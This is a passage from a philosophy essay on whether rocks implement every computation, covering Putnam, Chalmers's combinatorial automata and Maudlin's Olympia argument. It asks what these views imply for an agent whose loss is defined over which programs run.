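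The freedom to choose a labelling also gives an agent an easy way to lower its loss. We can write the loss as *L*(*w*, *d*), where *w* is the physical world and *d* is the labelling. Rewiring the circuit changes *w*, whereas deciding that 5 volts stands for 1 changes only *d*. If *d* is whatever labelling the agent uses at the time, the second agent can reduce its loss from 1 to 0 without touching the circuit. In the same way, an agent that wanted to end someone's suffering could do it by describing the person's brain differently.

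Whether an agent would want to do this depends on which labelling it uses to judge its plans. If it uses the labelling it will have afterwards, changing the labelling works as well as rewiring and takes less effort. If it uses its present labelling, it gains nothing, just as a person who wants to lose weight gains nothing by adjusting the scales. Its designers could ensure that it uses its present labelling by writing that labelling into the loss. The two agents in the example would then have different losses, despite stating them in the same words. But the labelling would also have to apply under every theory of physics that the agent considers, including theories without voltages, which is the translation problem that losses over computations were meant to avoid.

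On Preston's version, what a device computes depends on a past act of assigning digits to its states, so an agent cannot lower its loss just by changing its mind. The agent might still be able to assign digits again, as a central bank can issue new notes. A worse problem is that nobody ever assigned digits to the states of a diamond or a human brain. Preston accepts that natural systems compute only if we extend the concept to them. Without that extension, a loss defined over computations would exclude everyone whose mind runs in a brain.

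The observer claim creates a further difficulty for anyone who thinks minds are computations. If a program runs only when an observer interprets something as running it, and the observer is also a program, then that observer exists only if another observer interprets something as running it, and so on without end. Searle does not face this regress, because he thinks biological processes in the brain produce minds without anyone's interpretation.

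## How universal implementation would make a loss constant

If rocks run every program, an agent with a loss over computations has no reason to prefer one action to another. The argument for this has three premises:

1. The loss depends only on which programs run.
2. Every physical system above some minimal size runs every program.
3. Every outcome that the agent can bring about contains such a system.

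It follows that the same programs run in every outcome the agent can bring about, so every outcome has the same loss. Let *R*(*w*) be the set of programs that run in outcome *w*. By the first premise, the loss *L*(*w*) equals *g*(*R*(*w*)) for some function *g*. By the other two, *R*(*w*) is always the set *P* of all programs, so *L*(*w*) = *g*(*P*) for every *w*. A policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation, can only change how likely the outcomes are, so every policy has an expected loss of *g*(*P*). The agents in infra-Bayesian physicalism judge a policy by its worst-case expected loss over a set of probability assignments, which here is also *g*(*P*).

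Suppose program H represents someone having a happy afternoon and program S represents someone suffering. The loss starts at 0, rises by 10 if S runs and falls by 1 if H runs. The agent controls one computer and can run H on it, run S on it or leave it off.

| What the agent does | What runs on the everyday view | Loss | What runs if everything runs everything | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs H | H | −1 | H and S | 9 |
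| Runs S | S | 10 | H and S | 9 |
| Leaves the computer off | Neither | 0 | H and S | 9 |

On the everyday view, the agent should run H and, above all, avoid running S. If everything runs everything, the desk under the computer is already running both, and the loss is 9 in every row. If the weights were reversed, the loss would be −9 in every row, and the agent would regard every outcome as very good but still have no reason to use the computer.

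Brian Tomasik comes close to this conclusion in *How to Interpret a Physical System as a Mind*, an essay on his website Reducing Suffering. He imagines three software copies of one person, one in a blue room and two in red rooms. Each copy has to bet on the colour of its room without seeing it. Tomasik thinks they should bet on red, because two of the three will then win. But there are also contrived mappings, which he calls "joke interpretations", on which the walls of buildings contain copies that win money whatever the software does. He writes that it doesn't much matter how the person bets if they are happy to identify with those copies too.

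*The Cacophony Hypothesis*, an essay about simulation, starts from the idea that any collection of things can serve as input to a function that turns it into a simulated world. On this view, infinitely many simulations are always going on around us, and starting another one creates no new mind. For the agent in the table, running S would then add no suffering to what already exists.

### Testing the premises

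Many people who hold computationalist views also care about things other than which computations run. Tomasik's *Which Computations Do I Care About?* suggests that a broad class of abstract minds deserves our concern as long as they run the right algorithms. Someone could agree with this and also want to preserve old buildings. Their loss would be *g*(*R*(*w*)) + *h*(*w*), where *h* measures the damage to old buildings. If every physical system runs every computation, the first term is constant and only *h* affects their decisions, even if they care a thousand times more about suffering than about architecture.

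The argument needs less than the second premise, because it is enough if every system runs the programs that affect the loss. In *Dancing with pixies*, Bishop (2002) defends a weaker claim than Putnam's: over a limited period, every open system goes through the series of states that a given program passes through on a given input (the program's trace). If H and S are runs of particular programs on particular inputs, and going through the trace is enough to run a program, Bishop's claim produces the same table. Whether going through the trace is enough depends on whether transitions that never happen matter, and Bishop denies that they do.

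How large a system must be to implement a computation depends on the physics. Tomasik describes a tiny Turing machine whose state at any moment is five numbers, and matches it to five gas molecules at three successive moments, with each molecule's position standing for one number. He also reports Paul Almond's suggestion that a single electron could run any algorithm under a complex enough interpretation, but he doubts this because each state of a computation usually needs its own physical state. If physical states vary continuously, as Putnam assumed, even a small object passes through as many distinct states as we like. If an object has only finitely many states, it may have too few to implement long programs, and the loss could still depend on which of those run. But a pebble has so many atoms that it could probably implement a brief episode of suffering.

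The third premise is false if the agent can bring about an outcome that contains nothing. No program would run in that outcome, so the loss in the example would be 0, compared with 9 in every other outcome. The agent would then want to destroy everything, including the happy people. With the weights reversed, it would care only that at least one pebble survived.

It's unlikely that any agent could destroy everything, and even that wouldn't change a loss that depends on the universe's whole history. Kosoy explained to Filan that the physical states in infra-Bayesian physicalism can be such histories. A universe's history includes any agent that exists in it and every rock that existed before the agent, so no action can make that history empty.

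### Copies and outputs

The loss in the table depends on whether a program runs anywhere, so a single pebble that implemented every program would make it constant. Kosoy's agents have losses of this kind, since they ignore how many copies of a program run.

Such a loss can be constant even if rocks compute nothing. If the universe is infinite and varied enough to contain every possible brain, both H and S run somewhere in it. A stricter account of implementation wouldn't change this, as long as it still allows brains to run H and S.

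Counting copies leads to a different failure. Suppose the loss is 10 times the number of runs of S minus the number of runs of H. If a rock runs both programs, so does each half of the rock, and each half of those halves. If matter and time are continuous, this division never ends, and the loss is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. The agent can't even say that the outcomes are equally good. If there is a smallest piece of matter and a shortest interval of time, the numbers are finite. But anything that can be interpreted as a run of S can also be interpreted as a run of H of the same length, so the two numbers are equal and the loss is 9 times that number. An agent that wanted to reduce suffering would try to reduce the amount of matter.

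Counting minds can also be a problem with ordinary software. *Moral patienthood of simulated minds allows uncountabe infinity of value* describes a hypervisor, a program that manages virtual machines, in which every real number is the address of a machine. A user can start all the machines between two addresses with one command. If each machine runs a mind, finite hardware seems to contain uncountably many minds. A commenter replied that a computable hypervisor cannot run uncountably many different machines, only a countable number of segments. The reply seems right about different machines, but it doesn't settle whether identical machines in one segment count as one mind or many, a question Kosoy thinks has no answer.

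Even if every rock runs every program, a loss that also depends on what programs output doesn't become completely constant, because the agent is itself a program and its choice is that program's output. If the loss is 0 when the agent's program outputs "help" in response to a plea and 1 when it outputs "refuse", the agent still has a reason to help. The agent's choice also affects the output of larger programs that contain its program. In a program that simulates the agent's village, for example, the agent's output determines whether its neighbours get help.

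The agent can still do nothing about programs that don't contain it, such as H and S. A village that exists only under a contrived mapping of a rock also matters as much as the street outside. And if every program runs, for every village in which the output "help" saves a neighbour, there is another in which the same output sets off a bomb. The agent needs a reason to give more weight to the first village, and the fact that both programs run isn't one.

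### Accepting the conclusion

Some authors accept that rocks run every program. The roboticist Moravec reached this view in *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence* (1998) by asking what makes something a simulation. A weather simulation is useful only if another program can translate its numbers into pictures, which limits how strangely it can encode the weather. But a simulation's inhabitants, if it has any, experience their lives whether or not anyone outside can translate it. In principle, a huge lookup table can translate anything, even the passing of time, into any series of events. He concluded that the jostling of atoms in a rock can be seen as the working of a self-aware mind, although we may never find the table that translates it.

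He recognized that this had "scary moral implications". If simulations only give us a view of worlds that exist anyway, mistreating a person seems no worse than choosing a cruel action in a video game. Moravec replied that our choices still determine which world we go on to live in, and that physical acts, unlike moves in a game, have consequences that spread and can't be undone. But he accepted that someone who builds a sealed simulation full of people in agony isn't necessarily more wicked than a novelist with unhappy characters. On his view, the important things are the effect on those who watch and the risk that the victims will escape and take revenge.

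This gives people a reason to be careful, but no reason to care about the victims. It replaces a loss over computations with concern for one's own future. It also requires a way to pick out that future from the others, which Moravec regards as equally real. He suggests that we are most likely to find ourselves in the simplest universes that can contain us. So he too must weight some interpretations more than others, at least when he predicts his own future.

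Moravec compares the set of all interpretations to a library of all possible books in alphabetical order. The library contains every good story, but finding one means choosing its first letter, then its second and so on, which takes as much work as writing it. The library as a whole contains no information, and neither does *P*, the set of all programs, so a number that depends only on *P* can't guide anyone's actions.

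Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) explores a very similar idea, the *dust theory*. Yee (1995) writes in a review, also titled *Permutation City*, that one can always find some collection of dust particles that fits any required pattern. In the novel, a man runs a simulated copy of himself with its moments out of order, to test whether the order affects the copy's experience. If the order and place of events don't matter, then events scattered across the universe can form any life.

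Readers asked Egan why characters who believe this should care about achieving their goals, since the same events will happen to versions of them anyway. In *The Dust Theory*, Egan answers that some people would become passive and others would not, and that he chose the more interesting story. This is psychologically plausible, but it doesn't give his characters a reason to act.

Egan knows of no convincing refutation of the theory on purely logical grounds, but he doesn't take it very seriously because our universe is too orderly. If every arrangement of dust that contained observers were real, he argues, those in which the observers were surrounded by chaos would outnumber the orderly ones by billions to one. His argument relies on observation, which is rare in this debate, but it also requires comparing the sizes of two collections that may both be infinite. Moravec could also reply that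 simple universes have more weight, but he would then have to give up the idea that all interpretations are equally valid, which is what made the loss constant.

Someone who thinks universal implementation is probably true need not change their behaviour. Suppose they are 99% confident in it and give the everyday view the remaining 1%. For the three actions in the table, running H has an expected loss of 8.90, leaving the computer off 8.91 and running S 9.01. The actions rank in the same order as on the everyday view, because universal implementation adds the same amount to each expected loss. But this calculation assumes that there is a fact about whether universal implementation is true. If rival definitions of implementation only express different values, the person has to decide what they care about, and assigning probabilities to the definitions won't help them do that.

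### Giving up computationalism

Bishop thinks the argument shows a problem with computationalism. If a program has experiences when it runs on a certain input, and every open system goes through the same states, then everything contains tiny minds, which he calls pixies. The SelfAwarePatterns blog post *Panpsychism and definitions of “consciousness”* (2016) originally presented this as Bishop's own view, but was corrected after he explained that he meant it as an absurd consequence of machine consciousness.

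Bishop's argument is about minds, but we can make a parallel one about value. If every computation runs in every outcome, and the value of an outcome depends only on which computations run, then all outcomes are equally good. But some outcomes are better than others, so value must depend on something else. This version seems harder to resist. Moravec is willing to believe in minds in rocks, but few people could believe that it makes no difference whether a child is in pain. Even so, the argument only shows that the three premises can't all be true. One can still hold that value depends only on which computations run by denying that every computation runs in every outcome.

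Giving up computationalism solves less than it seems to, because other descriptions of the world are also open to joke interpretations, as Tomasik points out. Suppose pain is the firing of C-fibres, the nerve fibres that philosophers traditionally use as their example. If a C-fibre is anything with the right structure, we can find one in any block of matter, just as a sculptor can find a statue in it. We could insist on particular molecules in particular places, but then we would exclude creatures with different bodies, whose suffering might matter just as much. We could find a table in any block of matter too, yet nobody concludes that tables aren't a matter of structure. The writer who proposed the hypervisor example sided with Bishop, at least in part, by giving up the combination of utilitarianism and moral concern for digital minds. He noted that utilitarians could keep their view if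 they tied consciousness to quantum processes in the brain. They would still have to say which physical processes count, and an agent that was unsure about physics would face the translation problem again.

### Restricting implementation

The remaining option is to deny that rocks run every program. Mallah's *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations* argues that a computationalist must restrict the allowed mappings, and proposes a test of whether the parts of a system's state are independent. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* uses computational complexity to argue that the triviality arguments fail. Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* relies on the bridge transform, although the original form of the transform cannot show that a program is not running.

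Tomasik counts every mapping but gives each one a weight, and the weights for a given system add up to 1. The value of a system is the weighted average of the values of the computations found under these mappings. In one of his proposals, a mapping's weight is proportional to 2 to the power of −*K*, where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that carries out the mapping. If it takes 100 bits to find S in a laptop and 150 bits to find H, S counts about a million billion times as much as H. So even if every system runs every program in some sense, a loss can vary between outcomes as long as it treats running a program as a matter of degree.

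However, simple mappings favour simple computations. Every physical process implements an automaton that passes from one state to another and stops, because we can call everything before noon the first state and everything after noon the second. Tomasik considers whether such computations are so common that they matter more than all human lives. If they do, the loss would still vary, but small changes in the amount of matter might outweigh anything that happened to people.

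### Four requirements

Whether a restriction excludes mappings or gives them weights, it has to meet four requirements to be of use to an agent whose loss is defined over computations:

1. Some programs run and others do not, or at least some count for much more than others.
2. The agent's choices affect which programs run.
3. Observers who agree about the physical facts also agree about which programs run.
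4. A harmless redescription of the world does not change which programs run.

Under Putnam's theorem, every computation runs, so the first requirement fails and a loss over computations is constant. Searle's claim that computation depends on an observer has the same result in a universe without observers, because no computation runs there.

An account of implementation can distinguish programs that run from programs that don't and still give the agent no way to affect which ones run. Tomasik considers choosing the computation that best balances simplicity against how well it predicts the system's physical behaviour, and notes that this might pick out the true laws of physics. The laws of other possible universes would then not be running, but the agent couldn't change which laws run. If its loss depended only on that, all its options would be equally good.

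The third requirement excludes cases like the circuit that computes AND or OR depending on which voltage we call 1. Tomasik's weights may fail it too, because he regards choosing them as an ethical judgement rather than a discovery. On his view, two people could agree on every physical fact about a laptop and still disagree about how much suffering it contains.

The fourth requirement is also needed because people could reach agreement by convention. Suppose everyone agrees that a program runs if the mapping used to find it takes fewer than 1,000 bits to write in a certain programming language. A physicist can describe a rock by the positions of its atoms or by the waves that pass through it, and can convert either description into the other without losing information. A mapping that is short in one description may be long in the other, so whether the rock contains someone in agony could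 depend on which description the physicist uses.

Renaming 0 and 1 or changing the units of measurement is surely harmless, but it is difficult to say which other redescriptions are. If every reversible relabelling of a rock's states were harmless, any two objects that passed through the same number of distinct states would run the same programs, and Putnam's conclusion would follow again.

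## The counterfactual reply and Chalmers's combinatorial automata

Putnam's proof covers only what his rock did from 12:00 to 12:07, as it alternated between A and B, but an automaton's rule gives a next state for every state. Chalmers argues that a system implements an automaton only if it would follow the whole rule. For a rule that takes A to B, this means that if the system were in a state that maps to A, however it got there, it would pass into a state that maps to B. He calls this lawful "if" a *strong conditional*. Logicians also use a much weaker "if", the material conditional. In that sense, "if A, then B" is true of the rock as long as B followed whenever A occurred during those seven minutes.

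### Where the rock fails

The rock fails Chalmers's test even for the transitions it actually makes. Putnam defined his regions by the rock's exact microscopic condition on one occasion, in one set of surroundings. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock would probably have gone from s₃ to some condition outside all seven regions, so it would have been in neither A nor B. Putnam could hardly reply that the rock is sheltered from such disturbances, because he relied on outside signals to show that it is never in the same condition twice.

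Nothing in the rock corresponds to the transitions that the automaton doesn't make during the run, either. Suppose an automaton has four states, and A leads to B, B to A, C to D and D to A. If it starts in A, it alternates between A and B forever, so Putnam's mapping assigns no physical states to C and D. We could label two conditions that the rock was never in as C and D, but we would have no reason to think that a rock in the first condition would pass into the second. Read as a material conditional, "if C, then D" is true of the rock simply because the rock is never in C. To implement the automaton, the rock would have to match its whole rule, and Putnam's mapping matches only one trace.

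Chalmers therefore amends the definition. A system implements an inputless automaton during a period if some mapping *f* meets two conditions:

1. Every state of the automaton has at least one physical state mapped to it.
2. For every transition P → Q in the rule, being in any physical state *p* with *f*(*p*) = P would cause the system to pass into some state *q* with *f*(*q*) = Q.

He allows Putnam to join dissimilar physical states with "or", because he doubts that there is an objective line between natural and unnatural states that could rule this out.

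Putnam objected that counterfactuals depend on an obscure measure of similarity between possible worlds. Chalmers answers that Putnam was thinking of a different counterfactual, "if the rock had not been in A, it would not have passed into B". To assess that, we have to decide which other state the rock would have been in. Chalmers's conditional covers all the situations in which the system is in A, however similar they are to the actual one. He compares it to the law of gravity, which wouldn't be a law if two masses attracted each other only between 12:00 and 12:07 today because of unusual conditions.

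Chalmers's requirement is still somewhat vague, since he says "all (or perhaps most)" situations and leaves open whether to exclude extraordinary surroundings. He needs some exceptions, because no laptop would keep working in a furnace. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, expects the standard of reliability to vary with context. The vagueness matters less for Putnam's rock, whose transitions fail at the slightest disturbance and so would not count as reliable by any reasonable standard.

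### A clock and a dial

According to Sprevak, many philosophers at the time thought that strong conditionals were enough to defeat the triviality arguments. Chalmers had thought so too, but in his 1996 paper he showed how to get around these conditionals with a clock and a dial. A *clock* is any part of a system that reliably passes through a series of states whatever happens around it. A *dial* is a part that someone can set to any of many positions and that stays there. Chalmers suggests that marks on a rock could serve as a dial and that patterns of radioactive decay might supply a clock. Sprevak notes that we could also put a wristwatch inside the object.

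Chalmers proved that every system with a clock and a dial implements every inputless automaton, even on the amended definition. Let [*i*, *j*] be the state in which the clock reads *i* and the dial is at *j*. If the system starts in [1, 1], it passes through [2, 1], [3, 1] and so on, because the clock advances and the dial stays fixed. To implement the four-state automaton, we map [1, 1] to A and label the later states by following the automaton's rule. The sequence from A never reaches C or D, so we map [1, 2] to C and label the states that follow it in the same way.

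| Clock reading | Dial at 1 | Dial at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C |
| 2 | B | D |
| 3 | A | A |
| 4 | B | B |
| 5 | A | A |

Suppose the dial is at 1, so that C and D never occur. The system still satisfies the conditional for C. It would be in C only if its clock were at 1 and its dial at 2, and it would then pass into [2, 2], which is D. From D it would pass into [3, 2], which is A. Every state labelled A leads to one labelled B, and every state labelled B leads to one labelled A. To implement an automaton with more unvisited states, the system would only need more positions on the dial. The last clock reading has no successor, but Chalmers solves this by assuming a clock that never runs out of new states.

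Chalmers concluded that inputless automata are too simple to describe a mind, not that implementation is trivial. The states of such an automaton form unbranching chains that end in cycles, and a clock and a dial can reproduce any such structure. These chains leave out people's ability to respond to events in more than one way. A wind-up toy or a videotape of Chalmers's life might go through the same sequence of states as he does, but he denies that either would be a cognitive system. Maudlin and Bishop object that unrealized possibilities can't affect what someone experiences.

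A person who is blind, deaf and paralysed might seem to be a mind without inputs or outputs. Chalmers replies that we can count stimulation of the optic nerve or the visual cortex as input. The person's brain would respond to such stimulation if it occurred.

We can't set inputless automata aside so easily when a loss is defined over computations. Kosoy and Appel's agent that wants gliders cares about a grid whose cells change without any input from outside. If we treat each complete pattern of a finite grid as a single state, a clock and a dial with enough states implement the evolution of every such grid, so any suitable watch would implement grids that contain gliders.

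### Adding inputs and outputs

Inputs make the construction harder because the same state can lead to different next states depending on the input. The traffic light with a sensor changes from Red to Green if a car is waiting and stays Red if not. The clock moves the system from [1, 1] to [2, 1] in either case, so if we map [1, 1] to Red, [2, 1] would have to be both Green and Red. Putnam's weaker claim, that any object with the right inputs and outputs implements the automaton, has a similar problem. He matched the object's states to one series of inputs, and his construction doesn't ensure the right transitions for any other series.

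Chalmers again solved this problem, by adding an *input memory*, a part that enters a different state for every possible series of inputs, such as a list of all the inputs so far. For the traffic light, we map the state with an empty list to Red. The list "car" counts as Green and the list "no car" as Red. Both "car, car" and "car, no car" count as Amber, because Green leads to Amber either way. No physical state needs two labels, because no two series of inputs lead to the same physical state. If the automaton has states that no series of inputs reaches from the starting state, we use another position of the dial to start from one of them.

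The system must still give the right outputs for every possible sequence of inputs, so most objects no longer qualify. But among systems with the right behaviour, the internal workings hardly matter. For example, Chalmers's device that only prints zeros still implements the primality tester if it has an input memory and a dial. If minds depended only on automata of this kind, two people with the same behavioural dispositions would have the same mental states, provided each carried a video camera and a dial in their pocket.

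This result assumes that inputs and outputs must be of the right physical type, such as key presses and printed text. A loss meant to apply under any physics can't be defined in terms of such types. Sprevak argues that if any mapping from physical states to inputs and outputs is allowed instead, requiring the right inputs and outputs excludes almost nothing.

Chalmers describes a second route from functionalism to behaviourism. Any two automata that give the same outputs for the same inputs implement a common, simpler automaton that also gives those outputs. Plausibly, if this simpler automaton is enough to produce someone's behaviour, their mental states depend on it and not on any extra structure. Everyone with the same behaviour would then have the same mental states, with or without a camera. Chalmers concludes that a functionalist has to reject either this principle or the use of ordinary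 automata.

### States with parts

Chalmers's solution was to use *combinatorial-state automata*. The state of such an automaton is a vector, or list of components, each of which can take finitely many values. A rule gives each component's next value as a function of the present values of all the components and any inputs. In the Game of Life, for example, each cell is a component. In a Turing machine, the components are the squares of the tape and the state of the read-write head.

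To implement such an automaton, a physical system must have a distinct region for each component. We map the states of each region to the values of its component, and the strong conditionals must hold for every combination of values.

For example, an automaton could have two components, X and Y, each of which is 0 or 1. The next X is the current Y. The next Y is 1 if exactly one of the current values is 1, and 0 otherwise.

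| Present X and Y | Next X and Y |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

Suppose we try Putnam's method on a wall, using its left half for X and its right half for Y. Over three minutes, the left half passes through the states l₁, l₂ and l₃ while the right half passes through r₁, r₂ and r₃. The automaton can go from (0, 1) to (1, 1) and then to (1, 0). To match this, we label l₁ as 0 and l₂ and l₃ as 1, and we label r₁ and r₂ as 1 and r₃ as 0.

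These labels also apply to combinations that never occurred. If the left half were in l₁ and the right half in r₃, the wall would be in 0, 0, and its next state would have to be 0, 0 too. If the halves were in l₃ and r₁, the wall would be in 1, 1 and would have to pass into 1, 0. The wall was in only three of the nine possible combinations. With an ordinary automaton we could choose a separate label for each of the other six, but here the labels of the halves determine all six.

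Putting a separate clock in each half doesn't help, because in a real implementation the two halves have to affect each other in the way the rule describes. If X is 0, it has to stay 0 when Y is 0 and become 1 when Y is 1. But a clock in the left half would move from one reading to the next regardless of what happened in the right half.

The number of conditionals grows quickly because the rule covers every combination of values. Two components with ten values each have 20 values between them but 100 combinations. A third component raises these numbers to 30 and 1,000. In general, *n* components with *k* values each have *nk* values and *kⁿ* combinations.

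In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012, written in 1993), Chalmers considers an automaton with 1,000 components that can each take ten values. An implementation has to satisfy at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰ conditionals, each of which specifies one of at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible next states. He puts the chance that an arbitrary set of physical states would satisfy them all at less than one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ raised to the power of 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

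This is the chance that one arbitrary mapping works, whereas a triviality argument only needs some mapping to work. But searching for a better mapping wouldn't help much. Suppose each half of the wall has ten distinguishable states. There are about a million ways to label these 20 states with 0s and 1s. For each labelling, the wall would have to behave correctly from 100 combinations of states. If its behaviour were random and the labels evenly divided, it would have about a one in four chance of behaving correctly from each combination. The chance of getting all 100 right is about 6 in 10⁶¹, so trying all million labellings would make almost no difference.

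However, the behaviour of physical objects isn't random. Clocks and dials are very orderly, and contrived implementations exploit this.

### Contrived implementations that remain

Chalmers found a contrived implementation of his own automata. Suppose a system has three regions, each containing a string of symbols. At every step, each region replaces its string with a copy of all three strings followed by the latest input. Each string then records everything that led to it, so we can label it by following the automaton's rule. Different combinations of strings lead to different new strings, so the labels never conflict.

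But the strings triple in length at each step. After 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length, and the system would soon be larger than the known universe. Chalmers argues that any implementation without the right causal structure would grow in this way, so no realistic object could be one. He still thinks the definition should exclude such systems. He suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition but admits that he doesn't know how to spell this out. The agents in infra-Bayesian physicalism consider many possible theories of physics, and in some of them storage may be unlimited, so the size of these systems is less reassuring for a loss defined over computations.

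Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, suggests that finite combinatorial automata without inputs still have trivial implementations, much like those that combinatorial automata were meant to exclude. We can construct one for X and Y by linking the two halves of the wall. Each half gets a clock and a dial. The two clocks always show the same reading, and the two dials are always at the same position. When the dials are at 1, we label the halves so that the wall goes from (0, 1) to (1, 1) to (1, 0) and back to (0, 1). When the dials are at 2, we label both halves 0 at every reading. All four combinations of X and Y are now possible, and each is followed by the correct combination.

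This works only because the dials can't differ. Suppose someone forced the left dial to 2 while the right one was at 1, when the wall counted as 0, 1. X should then become 1, but the left half counts as 0 at every reading when its dial is at 2. Chalmers can exclude the example because he requires the components to be independently variable. A defender of the example could reply that forcing the dials apart damages the system, much as cutting a wire damages a laptop, and that Chalmers may already have to make exceptions for extraordinary circumstances. To settle this, Chalmers would need to say which changes to a system the conditionals cover.

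Sprevak regards the independence of the components as the most important part of the account, because without it combinatorial automata are just ordinary automata in a different notation. He shows this by coding each vector as a product of powers of primes, so that (1, 2) becomes 2¹ × 3², or 18. Each vector gets a different number, and an ordinary automaton with these numbers as its states makes the same transitions. Chalmers agrees that he needs some such condition. If components could overlap freely, "X is 0" could mean that the whole wall is in one of the states mapped to (0, 0) or (0, 1), and a single clock with a dial would again be enough to implement the automaton.

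Sprevak points out that requiring each component to have its own region is too strict. A computer could store different components as radio waves of different frequencies in the same place. Chalmers himself mentions virtual memory, in which a piece of data is stored wherever there is free space. He leaves open whether a weaker condition would be enough.

Sprevak also argues that requiring a separate region for each component doesn't rule out enough implementations. He takes several regions of an object that share borders. By Putnam's theorem, each region implements any automaton we like, and we can treat events at the borders as the inputs and outputs that connect these automata. The whole object then implements any combinatorial automaton. Sprevak says it isn't hard to extend this argument to strong conditionals, but that seems doubtful, because each region would have to respond correctly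 to states its neighbours never entered. If every region did this by recording everything that reached it from its neighbours, the records would probably grow as fast as Chalmers's strings. If each region passed on only the present value of its component, the records could stay small, but the regions would then be interacting much as the automaton's rule requires.

### Whether these are the right automata

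Several philosophers published commentaries on the 2012 paper, and Chalmers responded in *The Varieties of Computation*. A common objection was that combinatorial automata are a poor way to describe other kinds of computation. In a Turing machine, the head controls the process and the tape holds the data. The head also has to pass over every square in between to get from square 1 to square 15,000. Sprevak argues that both features disappear when we rewrite the machine as one long vector with one large table of transitions. We could add them back by marking some components as data and others as control, but other kinds of computer would need incompatible markings.

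Brown objects that combinatorial automata don't represent algorithms clearly, and that they are too powerful because they can perform any computation in a single step. The next state can be any function of the present one, so the transition rule can go straight from a question to its answer. He adds that, without restrictions, they could "compute" functions that no computer can compute. Chalmers had recognized that automata with infinitely many components need restrictions to stop them from encoding an infinite amount of information. Miłkowski (2011) objects that Chalmers's account leaves out properties such as timing, which matter for explaining how a brain works.

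Scheutz (1999), in *When Physical Systems Realize Functions*, argues that no account based on matching physical states to computational states can overcome Putnam's theorem, given the standard notions of computation. He proposes instead to start from physical theories and ask which functions a system realizes according to them.

Chalmers accepts that translating other machines into combinatorial automata involves some arbitrary choices, such as whether writing a symbol and moving the head count as one transition or two. He thinks little depends on them. That may be true if the aim is to show that brains run computations and walls mostly don't. But anyone defining a loss that depends on whether program S runs has to specify which automata count as S. If they allow a translation that performs the whole program in one step, a device that jumps from the first state of S to the last would count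 as running S without any of the suffering in between. If they allow only detailed translations, they have to decide how much detail is enough.

### The four requirements

Chalmers's account does well on the first requirement, that some programs run and others don't. Most walls don't run even a simple combinatorial automaton, and almost nothing should run a complex one unless it was built or evolved to do so. Putnam's theorem therefore no longer makes a loss constant if the loss is defined over automata of this kind. This depends on the requirement that the components be independent. Without it, every clock with a dial would run every finite grid of the Game of Life.

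An agent can also affect which programs run, because it can build a computer or take one apart. But the definition only determines which automaton a system implements, not which states the automaton actually passes through. A computer could satisfy every conditional for a program that simulates a person and never enter a state in which that person suffers. The loss therefore has to depend on the actual history of states as well as on the conditionals.

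On the third requirement, the account resolves the dispute over whether the circuit computes AND or OR. A system implements an automaton if a suitable mapping exists, and here one exists for each, so observers should agree that the circuit runs both. Chalmers accepts that the same object can implement many automata and even support more than one mind. Shagrir argues in *Computation, implementation, cognition* that accounts that avoid universal implementation still allow one system to implement different complex automata at once, and he thinks this threatens the claim that running the right computation is enough for having a mind. A loss can count all the automata a system implements, although an agent that liked AND and disliked OR couldn't have this circuit run one without the other. Observers could still disagree about how reliable a transition must be and whether linked parts count as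 independent.

The fourth requirement is harder to meet. If components must occupy separate regions of space, a computer that stores them as waves of different frequencies in the same place doesn't implement the automaton, even though the components are separate and change independently when we describe the computer by its frequencies. Chalmers could insist that only regions of space count, but a loss that used this definition would depend on a particular way of dividing up the world and wouldn't apply to a theory of physics without regions of space.

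## Whether transitions that never happen can matter

On Chalmers's account, a machine runs a program only if it would have responded correctly to inputs it never received. Parts that do nothing during a run can therefore determine whether the machine is running the program. It is hard to believe that such parts could determine whether someone is in pain, because pain seems to depend on what is happening to them, not on what would have happened in other circumstances.

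In *Computation and Consciousness*, Maudlin (1989) used this to argue that no computational theory of consciousness can be right. Klein, in *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"*, notes that Maudlin presupposes that restrictions based on counterfactuals rule out the claim that rocks run programs. Maudlin's argument therefore applies to people who already accept the counterfactual reply to Putnam.

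### A machine that does almost nothing

Maudlin asks how little a machine could do and still be conscious. He supposes that running a certain program on a certain tape produces a toothache. Any machine that runs the program will do as a starting point. Maudlin calls his machine Klara and imagines it as clockwork, perhaps as large as the solar system. Its tape is a row of water troughs, each storing one digit by being full or empty.

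Klara moves back and forth along the tape, and its next move depends on whether the current trough is full. But for this run, we can work out in advance which troughs it will visit and what it will do at each. Maudlin rearranges the troughs in the order Klara visits them. If Klara visits a trough twice, he adds a second trough at the later position and joins the two with a pipe, so they fill and empty together.

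A much simpler machine can now make the same changes to the tape. An arm with a hose travels along the row from left to right, filling the troughs Klara would have filled and unplugging those Klara would have emptied. The arm doesn't run the program, because the water already in the troughs has no effect on it and it would make the same moves over any tape.

Maudlin restores the missing conditionals with spare machinery. For each step of the run, he adds a copy of Klara set to the state Klara would be in at that step, with a piece of wood jamming its gears. At each trough, a latch holds a float at the level the water should have when the arm arrives, and the arm releases the latch as it passes. The float stays still unless the water is at a different level, in which case it moves and pulls a chain that frees the copy for that step. Another chain stops the arm, and the copy carries on as the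 program requires.

Maudlin calls the whole machine Olympia. He counts it as being in a given program state if a running copy of Klara is in that state, or if the arm is over the trough for a step at which Klara would be in that state. Under this definition, Olympia goes through the right states whatever is on the tape, so it satisfies the conditionals. But on the expected tape, only the arm and the latches move, while the copies of Klara stay still and the chains stay slack.

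### Three claims that conflict

Maudlin derives a contradiction from three claims:

1. *Sufficiency*: any machine that runs the right program on the right tape has the toothache while it does so.
2. *Necessity*: a system can have the toothache only if it is performing a nontrivial computation.
3. *Supervenience*: what a system experiences during a period depends only on its physical activity during that period.

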